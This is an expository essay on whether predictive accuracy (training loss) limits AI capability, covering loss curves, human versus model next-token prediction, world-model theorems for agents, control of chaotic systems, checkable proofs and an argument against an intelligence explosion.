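Ivanov is also unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if the companies could no longer lower the loss and put all their effort into other methods, which is the scenario in the ceiling argument. The models might then improve faster than 6.9 points a year because more people would be working on those methods, or the gains might run out because post-training needs a better base model. We can't tell which from the eighteen months of data, because the companies were lowering the loss and improving the other methods at the same time.

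### Capable models with terrible losses

Ivanov notes in a footnote that a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single "zebra" in the test text makes the loss infinite. Such a model could still prove theorems and run a company using words without a Z.

If one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a model gives each of these tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, they add 0.1 nats to its average loss. That is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet few users would notice the flaw. A model's loss rises with every event it wrongly rules out, whether or not the event matters for any task.

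Kaplan's objections to relying on the loss include a practical form of this problem. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that developers can shift the loss by changing how they arrange training and format the evaluation. Each company also measures the loss on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights. Kaplan's main objection is that the loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns that an agreement to limit the loss would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

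Kaplan still calls the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. Anthropic's curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, gives some reason to agree. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss, and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

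According to Faisal, Kaplan's summary is that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum. The second half seems right, since GPT-4o's loss would have been a poor guide to what o3 could do. The first half holds for models trained on a wide range of text and then given competent post-training, though not always. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction training to two versions of a small model called OLMo-1B, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. The version trained on more text scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. They explain that the longer training had made the model more fragile, so later changes damaged more of what it had learned.

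### People against small language models

The comparisons above are all between language models. If predicting text measured intelligence in general, people should be good at it, at least compared with the weak models of a few years ago. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested this in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022).

In one experiment, about 60 people read the start of a passage from the web and guessed the tokens that followed one at a time, seeing the correct answer after each guess. They made about 18,500 guesses and got 29% right. Even small models did better, including Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold.

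A count of correct guesses ignores how confident people were, so a second experiment estimated their loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, but people can estimate how much more likely one token is than another. For example, someone might think "mat" is twice as likely to come next as "sofa" and four times as likely as "roof". If those are the only three options, their weights relative to "mat" are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75, so the person's probability for "mat" is 1/1.75, or 57%.

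With 50,000 tokens the sum is too long to ask about, so the researchers estimated it from a sample. They showed people the true next token beside one drawn from a small language model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. If the model draws token y with probability g(y), then

1/p(true) = the average of [p(y)/p(true)] / g(y) over many draws.

Dividing by g(y) corrects for the model drawing some tokens more often than others. People again did worse than small models such as Ada.

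The language model Ada predicted text better than people did, though by almost anyone's standard it was less capable. In 2022 an ordinary adult could plan a journey, learn a new card game from its rules or notice that a contract contradicted itself, and Ada could do none of these reliably. The comparison is unfair to people in that the models had practised on billions of tokens and the participants had barely practised, but this difference partly explains the result. Much of the loss on web text comes from details such as a website's standard phrases or the point at which a word splits into two tokens, which models learn from long exposure and people have no reason to learn.

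The close relationship that Huang and colleagues found seems to depend on comparing systems of the same kind. Language models learn trivial and important patterns together, in roughly the same order, so the total number of patterns a model has learned is a good indicator of how many important ones it has learned. A person who learned about the world in another way can know most of the important patterns and few of the trivial ones.

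### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The opposite can happen too: a system can predict its data almost perfectly and still lack the understanding we would expect to find behind the predictions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a subject where everyone knows the right theory. Johannes Kepler described the shapes and timing of the planets' orbits in the early 1600s. Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance,

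F = G m₁m₂/r².

Newton's law does much more than Kepler's descriptions, since it also covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft.

Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, compared with about 0.2 for the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge.

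They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law. They gave it a little further training on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around the law should have needed only a few examples to apply it. They then used a program to search for the simple formula that best matched the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One contained the sine of the reciprocal of a sine. The network seems to have learned many local rules that worked for the orbits it saw.

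The difference would matter as soon as something changed. A planet in a circular orbit at a distance r from a sun of mass M moves at √(GM/r) and would need a speed of √(2GM/r) to escape. If half of the sun's mass suddenly disappeared, the escape speed would fall to √(2G(M/2)/r) = √(GM/r), which is the speed the planet already has, so it would leave and never come back. A predictor that had learned only the usual shapes of orbits would predict that the planet would keep circling.

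The same group found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks got very good at predicting legal moves, but on new tasks they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had learned the part of the position that the next move depended on.

These networks were small and trained on narrow data. The test shows which patterns a network tends to use when it learns a new task, so it can't rule out that some trace of Newton's law was there but unused. A defender of prediction could also fairly blame the training data. If some of the simulated suns had lost mass halfway through, a network that relied on the shapes of ordinary orbits would have had a higher loss. The variety of text on the internet may be one reason language models generalise as well as they do. But if this defence is right, a low loss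 shows understanding only as far as the test data require it.

Two models can also share the lowest possible loss and differ in ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Hong Liu and colleagues (2023) used artificial text from sources with known statistics, so they could tell when a model had reached that minimum. Training the model for longer, making it larger or changing the training method could not then improve its predictions, but did improve performance after further training on other tasks. The extra training changed how the models represented the text internally, and some representations were easier to reuse.

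This is the closest thing to a direct test of the ceiling argument for language models, and it is evidence against the strong form of premise 1. But the models and tasks were far simpler than today's, and the result doesn't show how much a modern model could gain after reaching the floor.

### Does post-training add ability or bring it out?

Pachocki argues that post-training, the training that follows the initial stage, mostly harnesses intelligence that came from prediction. If so, o3's abilities were in some sense already present in the base model, and the gap between the GPT-4o and o3 scores measures how badly GPT-4o used what it had learned. Post-training would then stop producing gains once a model used everything it had learned from text.

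One way to check is to give the base model many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try will almost certainly fail on a single try, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues compared models' success rates with one try and with many, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more likely to pick solutions the base model could already produce, and less likely to find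 some of the rarer ones.

Lucky guesses may account for some of this. The answers in one popular mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right one at least once in 256 tries. Longer training also gave a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks, and it succeeded on some tasks where the base model failed on every attempt.

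Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a base model to "already" have an ability. A base model gives every possible text a probability above zero, including a proof of every provable theorem. In that sense it already has every ability, as does a program that types random characters. The claim is informative only if we say how many attempts the model gets.

Repeated practice can greatly raise a model's success rate on a problem that takes 20 steps. If the base model gets each step right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. Practice on shorter problems might raise its success on each step to 80%. It would then solve the whole problem about once in 87 attempts, often enough to learn from its successes. If further practice brought each step to 98%, it would solve the problem two times out of three. For someone who wants to know what AI could do, that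 is a gain in capability, even though the model learned no new kind of step and its loss on ordinary text need not have changed.

The example also shows why post-training depends on prediction. In this type of reinforcement learning, the model learns from its successes, so the base model has to succeed occasionally. If it gets each step right only 10% of the time, it will almost never finish a 20-step problem and will rarely finish even a five-step one. A base model that predicts better can start training on harder problems.

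Post-training of this kind is also a poor source of facts. A pass-or-fail mark on a long solution carries at most 1 bit of information. A 500-token page that a model predicts with a loss of 0.8 nats per token contains about 577 bits that the model failed to predict, though many of them are useless to it. A model therefore probably gets most of its knowledge of chemistry or Portuguese from prediction, and becomes reliable at applying it through reinforcement learning.

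This makes Pachocki's view plausible as a description of where today's models get most of their knowledge, but less convincing as an account of what limits their capability. In Ivanov's sample, capability at a fixed loss kept rising throughout the 18 months. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, according to thezvi, but Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 162, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5 in Kaplan's post. The gap of about 25 points is approximate, because the scores come from different versions of the index and the Pro model uses more computing on each question, but it is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

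Someone who holds that intelligence is prediction can accept all of this and say that reinforcement learning also improves predictions, though not of text. A model that has practised thousands of proofs may have become better at judging which next step will help complete a proof, which would be a prediction about the effect of its own action. Neither OpenAI's curve nor Anthropic's measures this kind of prediction, because both show how well the model predicts text that someone else has already written.

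## Agents: do planning and problem solving require prediction?

An agent may be able to choose actions well without knowing much about what will happen next. For example, someone who has learned that thumping an old television brings back the picture can do so without knowing what happens inside it. If agents could become highly capable in this way, limits to prediction would matter much less to them.

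### Learning what pays

Researchers in reinforcement learning distinguish between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent uses a world model to simulate the outcomes of several courses of action, then picks the one with the best outcome. A model-free agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward in which situations, without simulating their outcomes.

Many model-free agents still predict future reward. For each action in each situation, they store an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. After every move, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus its estimate for the new situation, and adjusts the old estimate to reduce the difference.

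*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze to show that such an agent can predict how well it will do without being able to predict where it will be. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 1, and each step of distance reduces a place's value by 10%. A place three steps from the exit is then worth 0.9³, or 0.73, and a place four steps away is worth 0.66. An agent that always moves towards higher values takes a shortest route. But if two rooms are both three steps from the exit, they have the same value, so the agent can't tell from the values which of them a particular door leads to.

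Other model-free methods don't even store forecasts of reward. They make the agent more likely to repeat moves that came before a good result and less likely to repeat the others. This eventually produces a rule for which action to take in each situation. In noughts and crosses, a table with the right reply to every position never loses, and it assigns no probabilities. So for a fixed task, even the weak form of premise 1 is false if it means an agent must predict while it acts. Somebody still had to find the right replies, by calculation or by playing many games.

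Both methods work poorly when the goal changes. If someone moves the exit of the maze, an agent that follows its old Q-values goes to the wrong place, while an agent with a map can plan a new route at once.

### MuZero

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Earlier model-based programs for Atari games were built to predict every pixel of the next screen, and used much of their capacity on irrelevant detail. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) instead trained DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero to predict only the reward of each move, the total reward still to come, and which moves its own search would favour.

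MuZero chooses a move in four stages:

1. One network turns the board or the recent screens into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. Another network takes the hidden state and a possible move, and calculates the reward and the next hidden state.
3. A third network estimates from a hidden state how much reward is still to come and which moves look promising.
4. A search repeats stages 2 and 3 for many sequences of moves, 800 times per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, and MuZero favours the moves that the search explored most.

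MuZero's training does not require its hidden state to resemble the real board or screen. If an Atari game had a thousand stars twinkling at random in the background, any model predicting the screen would have a log loss of at least 1,000 bits per frame. MuZero could ignore the stars without lowering its score in the game.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program, at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about twenty times that of human testers, measured from the level of random play. It beat the best model-free program on 42 of them. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a model-free version of MuZero, without the search, on Ms. Pac-Man. This version learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

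MuZero's results also show where prediction errors may limit planning. In Go, it played as well as a program with a perfect model even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, searching longer helped only slightly, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model was less accurate in Atari games. If so, a better model would have made further search worthwhile.

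### The good regulator theorem

MuZero shows that a model can help an agent, but not that an agent needs one. The best-known attempt to prove that agents need models is a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Its title is "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in some state, a regulator sees the state and responds, and the two together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, in the sense of lowest entropy. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome in each state. The simplest optimal regulator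 also gives a single response in each state, so its responses are a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

The proof establishes much less than the title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the function can be constant. A guard who keeps a door locked day and night produces the same outcome whatever happens outside, so by this definition the guard's one response is a model of the street. Low entropy also has little to do with success in the usual sense, since a heating system that always brings a house to 50°C has zero entropy. The regulator in the proof is also given the current state, so it doesn't need to forecast anything.

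Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that applies to every successful regulator, including ones that sense only part of their surroundings. They show that an observer can consistently interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment. For example, if a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C, each of its internal states occurs only at certain room temperatures. An observer can interpret each state as a belief that the room is at one of those temperatures, and this belief will be true as long as the thermostat keeps working.

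The model can again be trivial. If the guard has only one internal state, the corresponding belief is that the street is in some condition a locked door can deal with. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the beliefs depend on how the observer chooses to describe the regulator. The theorem therefore doesn't show that successful control requires the kind of prediction that a limit on forecasting could affect.

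### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

Stronger conclusions need stronger assumptions about what the agent can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps making good decisions when conditions change, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causes at work in its environment.

For example, suppose an umbrella is worth taking only if the chance of rain is above 30%. We want to know how likely rain would be if the wind turned west. We tell the agent that the wind will turn west with probability α, and that otherwise the day will certainly be dry. We then raise α until the agent starts taking the umbrella. If this happens at α = 0.5, half the unknown chance equals 30%, so the chance of rain with a west wind is 60%.

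We can use the same test to find out what causes what. If someone forces a barometer's needle to "rain" and the agent ignores it, we learn that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

The proof assumes that we know what the agent wants and that its decision doesn't affect the environment, as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The best decision must also depend on the conditions, and the agent must cope with every change of this kind and every mixture of such changes. Even then, the result fails in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the error in the reconstruction is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

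The assumption about what the agent wants is essential. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model. An agent that takes an umbrella early may think rain is likely, or may just hate getting wet.

### Agents with many goals

Most planning involves actions that change the environment, but Richens and Everitt's proof excludes such actions. Richens and colleagues cover this case in a 2025 paper. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best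 chance possible.

Suppose an action leads from one state to another with probability p. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can ask the agent what it would do can work out p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a robot's jumps across a gap succeed 70% of the time. We ask it to make 100 jumps and let it choose beforehand how to win. If it presses the left button, it wins by making at most k successful jumps. If it presses the right button, it wins by making more than k. A perfect agent chooses the more likely way to win, so it presses the right button for every k up to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards. We can infer from where it switches that the chance of a successful jump is about 70%.

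This works even if the agent isn't very good. If it wins at least half as often as a perfect agent, it could press the wrong button only when k is between 68 and 71. For any other k, the wrong button would cut its chance of winning by more than half. For goals with 201 sub-goals and a δ of 0.5, the formula limits the error to at most 6.5 percentage points, and that limit is lower for longer goals.

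The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices give no information about the probabilities. Agents with longer goals can also remain ignorant of rare events, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability.

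Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to generalise is "ultimately bounded by their ability to learn how the world works". Of these theorems, theirs comes closest to the strong form of premise 1. However, it requires the agent to know the right probabilities, not to predict what will happen. The robot can't foresee whether a particular jump will succeed, and its average log loss can't be less than 0.881 bits per jump, as with the 70% coin. Yet an agent that knows the 70% can satisfy the theorem perfectly, because the theorem compares it with the best possible agent in the same unpredictable world. The entropy of the jumps may keep even the best agent's success rate low, but it doesn't stop other agents from doing equally well.

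A perfect model also isn't enough to make an agent capable. AlphaZero and a beginner who has learned the rules of Go can both predict exactly what any move will do to the board. AlphaZero plays far better because of how it uses the rules, so an agent can improve long after its model has become perfect. The theorem also takes the list of states and actions as given, so it leaves out the advantage of discovering an action nobody had considered.

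### Extensions and objections in 2026

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but for agents that sometimes choose at random, the reconstruction is less accurate and δ must be below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good average performance over a set of tasks instead of competence at every goal. Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of the state needs a memory that distinguishes between situations that call for different bets. In both of Nayebi's results, the agent has to know only what the tasks test.

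Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, come closest to a rebuttal. They show that no imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone can stay within a fixed failure rate on goals of every length. Small weaknesses can add up. If an agent's chance of achieving each sub-goal is 99% of the best possible, its chance of achieving a thousand of them is about one 23,000th of the best possible. Real agents will therefore rarely meet the 2025 theorem's condition for long goals, although this doesn't contradict the theorem, in which the length of the goals is fixed.

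Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals that depend only on one transition must know roughly how likely that transition is. It can still succeed if it is completely wrong about the rest of the world. For example, an agent that shops online has to know what the login and checkout pages do, but it can be wrong about pages it never uses.

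The experiments suggest that the theorems' conditions are stricter than necessary. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the formula useless, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Letcher and colleagues asked the same question about model-free agents with Q-values. Suppose a door may lead to room A, B or C, which an agent with a certain goal values at 1, 0.5 and 0. If the agent values the door at 0.5, the door might always lead to B, or it might lead to A half the time and C half the time. If the agent values the door at 0 when given another goal, for which only B has value, then the door never leads to B, so it must lead to A and C equally often. With enough goals of this kind, the Q-values determine the whole model.

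In practice, training an agent on a few goals was often enough to recover a world model from it. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, and recovered a model of the arm from agents trained on only four goals. Planning with this model worked almost perfectly for a new kind of goal, reaching a target speed. Agents that learn to pursue many goals therefore seem to acquire a world model even if their designers didn't build one in.

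### Control beyond the prediction horizon

An agent with a good model of a chaotic system still can't predict it far ahead. If the agent can measure the system and correct it as it goes, it may not need to. Control engineers have worked out exactly how much information this takes for systems in which an error grows by a constant factor. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, write such a system as

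xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ + zₙ − uₙ,

where x is the error, a is the factor by which it grows at each step, z is a random disturbance and u is the controller's correction.

In the pinball machine discussed earlier, errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, so even a forecast that starts with atomic precision fails after about 12 bounces. In a simplified version with a control system, errors grow exactly fivefold per bounce, and each bounce adds a random jolt of up to 0.1 mm. A sensor can send one of six messages to a device that can shift the ball's path at each bounce.

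1. The controller knows that the ball is within 0.6 mm of its intended path, so the range of possible positions is 1.2 mm wide.
2. The sensor reports which sixth of the range the ball is in. Each sixth is 0.2 mm wide, so the ball is at most 0.1 mm from the middle of that sixth.
3. The controller makes the correction that would put the ball back on its path if it were exactly in the middle.
4. The bounce multiplies the remaining error of 0.1 mm by five, and the jolt adds at most 0.1 mm. The ball is again within 0.6 mm of its path.

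The cycle can repeat for ever, although the sensor never locates the ball more finely than 0.2 mm, two million times the width of an atom. With a different number of messages, the result is as follows:

| Messages available per bounce | Bits per bounce | Largest possible error after many bounces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.00 | Grows by at least a quarter per bounce, without limit |
| 5 | 2.32 | Grows by 0.1 mm per bounce, without limit |
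| 6 | 2.58 | 0.60 mm |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.27 mm |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.15 mm |

The boundary is log₂ 5, about 2.32 bits. Each bounce makes the range of possible positions five times as wide, which adds 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and a message can't remove more bits of uncertainty than it carries. The data-rate theorem generalizes this to a growth factor a: to keep the error bounded, the controller needs more than log₂ a bits per step on average. Kostina and colleagues prove that if the number of possible messages must be the same at every step, the smallest number that works is the first whole number above a, which is six here. This holds even if the jolts have no maximum size, provided very large ones are rare enough.

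The Lyapunov exponent of this system is ln 5, and log₂ 5 is the same quantity in bits. The growth rate therefore sets both the prediction horizon and the amount of information needed for control. A forecaster has to obtain all the information at the start, with a starting measurement five times as precise for every extra bounce, whereas a steady supply of rough measurements is enough for control.

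The device must also be strong enough, which in this example means it sometimes has to shift the ball's path by 2.5 mm. If it could manage only 1 mm, any error above 0.25 mm would keep growing whatever the controller did, because an error of exactly 0.25 mm grows fivefold to 1.25 mm and a 1 mm shift only brings it back to 0.25 mm. A better sensor could help by catching errors earlier. With 16 messages, a ball that starts close to its path never strays as far as 0.25 mm from it.

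The controller still predicts, but only one bounce ahead. It needs rough estimates of how much the error will grow and what its own correction will do. It can tolerate some uncertainty about the growth, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) studies systems whose growth factor is random.

According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the minimum bit rate for controlling a linear system is the sum of the logarithms of its growth factors in all unstable directions, which are the directions in which errors grow. Nonlinear systems are harder, because keeping one near a chosen point is a different problem from bringing it back from anywhere. The atmosphere has an enormous number of unstable directions, and nobody has a device that could push on more than a few of them, so forecasting is still the main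 option for weather.

### Experiments on controlling chaos

Physicists have controlled real chaotic systems with small corrections. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke pointed out that a chaotic system contains many regular cycles that it would follow for ever if nothing disturbed it. The cycles are unstable, so the system drifts away from them. In their method, a controller waits until the system happens to come close to the desired cycle, then keeps it there with small, well-timed adjustments.

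William Ditto, Steven Rauseo and Mark Spano tested the method the same year on a metal ribbon that bends in a changing magnetic field. Left alone, the ribbon moved chaotically. They could hold it to a motion that repeated every cycle or every second cycle by making small changes to the field. They had no equations for the ribbon, so they calculated the corrections from recordings of how it moved near the desired cycle. They needed to predict its motion only in that small region, and only one cycle ahead.

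In 1992 Alan Garfinkel and colleagues applied a related method to pieces of rabbit heart that a drug had caused to beat irregularly. Electrical pulses at calculated moments often made the beating regular again. This may not have been control of chaos, since other researchers later showed that the same techniques can regulate a merely noisy system. But the distinction may not matter for stopping an irregular heartbeat.

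Chaos can even help a controller, because it amplifies small pushes as well as small errors. In the pinball example, a nudge of 0.1 mm moves the ball's path by 12.5 mm three bounces later. Space engineers use the same sensitivity to steer spacecraft through the combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun. In the 1980s NASA took ISEE-3, a spacecraft that had been studying the solar wind, and sent it through the tail of a comet, relying mostly on repeated passes by the Moon instead of fuel.

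### Problems whose answers can be checked

An agent can solve some problems without forecasting the outside world. A mathematician with two possible proofs doesn't have to predict which one is right, because checking the steps will show which one is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes mathematics, logic and algorithmic puzzles as closed worlds with explicit rules. It argues that people who think all reasoning requires a world model confuse the information a system has with the computation it performs.

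A recent example is the problem of whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to break down. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, September 2026) presented a proof by one of the company's AI systems that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. The formal verification took another 17 hours.

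Weather models approximate the same equations, and their forecasts of daily weather stop being useful after about two weeks. This limit didn't prevent the proof, because the agents had to find an argument that follows from the equations, not forecast a real fluid.

Checking alone isn't enough, because there are far too many arguments to check. As with the 20-step problems discussed earlier, an agent's success rate at each step matters a lot. If nobody can tell whether a 100-step proof works until it is complete, an agent that picks the right move half the time will need about 10³⁰ attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time will need about 38,000. So the agent still benefits greatly from better predictions of which moves will lead to a proof.

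A better way of searching can have as large an effect. Suppose the agent picks the right move only half the time, but can divide the proof into ten parts of ten steps and check each part separately. Each part takes about 1,000 attempts, so the whole proof takes about 10,000 instead of 10³⁰, even though the agent predicts individual moves no better than before. To find a useful way to divide the proof, however, the agent needs some judgement about which intermediate results are true and worth having.

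### Guesses about unfinished computations

The uncertainty in these judgements comes entirely from computation that has not been done. Ordinary probability theory handles such uncertainty badly, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them.

The logical inductors mentioned earlier were designed for this problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes them with an analogy to a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and an algorithm's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount of money.

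To meet this requirement, the algorithm must learn patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the algorithm must price shares in each possible output for ever larger inputs. If the three prices kept adding up to less than $1, a trader could buy all three shares and make a certain profit. The algorithm must therefore learn to make the prices add up to about $1, long before it can run the program on those inputs. If one output is more common than the others and there is no other pattern that an efficient strategy could exploit, the algorithm must also learn how often each output occurs.

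*Logical Induction* (2016) proves that an algorithm can assign sensible probabilities to the results of unfinished computations and improve them with more computing time and no new observations. The algorithm it describes is far too slow to use, and mathematicians and AI systems rely on much rougher guesses. Those guesses don't need new observations to improve either, so faster computers and better methods can keep refining them after forecasts of the outside world have reached their limit. Some computations will remain out of reach, such as recovering the seed of a secure pseudorandom generator.

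The advantage of checking also depends on whether the check covers what we care about. A program can pass every test and still do something its users don't want. No calculation can yet replace testing a new drug in patients, which can take years. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about agents that can't model their environment in advance. Such agents have to learn as they go, and only as fast as the environment responds.

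## Arguments over whether limits to prediction stop capability growth

An AI system that depends on drug trials or other slow experiments can't improve as fast as it can think. In 2017 Benthall used a more general version of this point to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system uses each gain in intelligence to improve itself further, at an increasing pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014).

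### Benthall's growth equation

Bostrom's model of growth is

dI/dt = O/R,

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is its recalcitrance, or how strongly it resists improvement. Some of the effort comes from outside engineers and some from the system itself, so O rises with I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

Benthall points out that R may rise too, for instance because the system makes the easy discoveries first. If O and R both rise in a straight line with I, then

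dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d).

Once I is large, b and d hardly matter, and I grows at a steady rate of about a/c. For example, suppose O equals I, and I starts at 1. R stays at 2 in the middle column of the table. In the last column, R equals 1 + I, so it also starts at 2 but rises as I grows.

| Years | Intelligence if R stays at 2 | Intelligence if R = 1 + I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 148 | 8.8 |
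| 20 | 22,026 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 5 × 10²¹ | 96.4 |

With rising recalcitrance (R), growth is roughly linear, which is far slower than an explosion but has no ceiling. The equation produces a ceiling only if R becomes infinite at some level of intelligence. If R is finite at every level, the system eventually passes any given level, though it may take a very long time.

Bostrom's model also has no units, as Benthall notes, which makes "linear" hard to interpret. If I is the logarithm of the length of the longest project a system can complete, then linear growth in I means that this length grows by the same factor every year, which most people would call exponential growth.

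Benthall then argues that R does become infinite for several ways of improving prediction. The argument treats prediction as Bayesian inference. The predictor starts by giving each hypothesis H a prior probability P(H). After seeing data D, it calculates

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H)/P(D),

where P(D|H) is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data. Benthall lists four things that a system could improve:

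| What the system could improve | Limit, according to Benthall | Recalcitrance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the calculation | Applying Bayes' rule exactly | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the calculation | The top speed of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| The prior | The true prior | Infinite, because the system can't change its prior intelligently |
| The data | None | Unknown, because it depends on the environment |

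Benthall concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code. It would also need faster hardware and better data, which may get harder to obtain as the easiest sources run out. If so, regulators who control hardware and data storage may matter more than algorithm designers, and several AI systems competing for resources are more likely than a single dominant one. Benthall doesn't consider the argument decisive.

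Benthall claims only that better prediction is *part* of becoming more intelligent, but infers that an obstacle to better prediction would prevent an intelligence explosion. This inference holds only if premise 1 is read in its strong form, on which an agent can't become more intelligent except by predicting better.

### Has any system reached these limits?

No system can do better than apply Bayes' rule exactly, and few systems can reach that limit. Suppose a machine has 120 parts, any of which may be faulty. There are 2¹²⁰ possible combinations of faults, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ a second would need 42 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Some problems have a shortcut. For example, if each part has its own warning light, the computer can consider the parts one at a time. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact updating is NP-hard in general, so a fast method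 for every case would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Real systems therefore approximate, and they can keep finding better approximations without ever reaching that limit.

The limit on speed is also less restrictive than it looks, because hardware limits how many operations a system can perform per second but not how many it needs for a prediction. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, the newest model design matched the score of a six-year-old design with about a quarter of the computing. There must be some minimum number of operations, but nobody knows what it is for any task as complex as predicting text.

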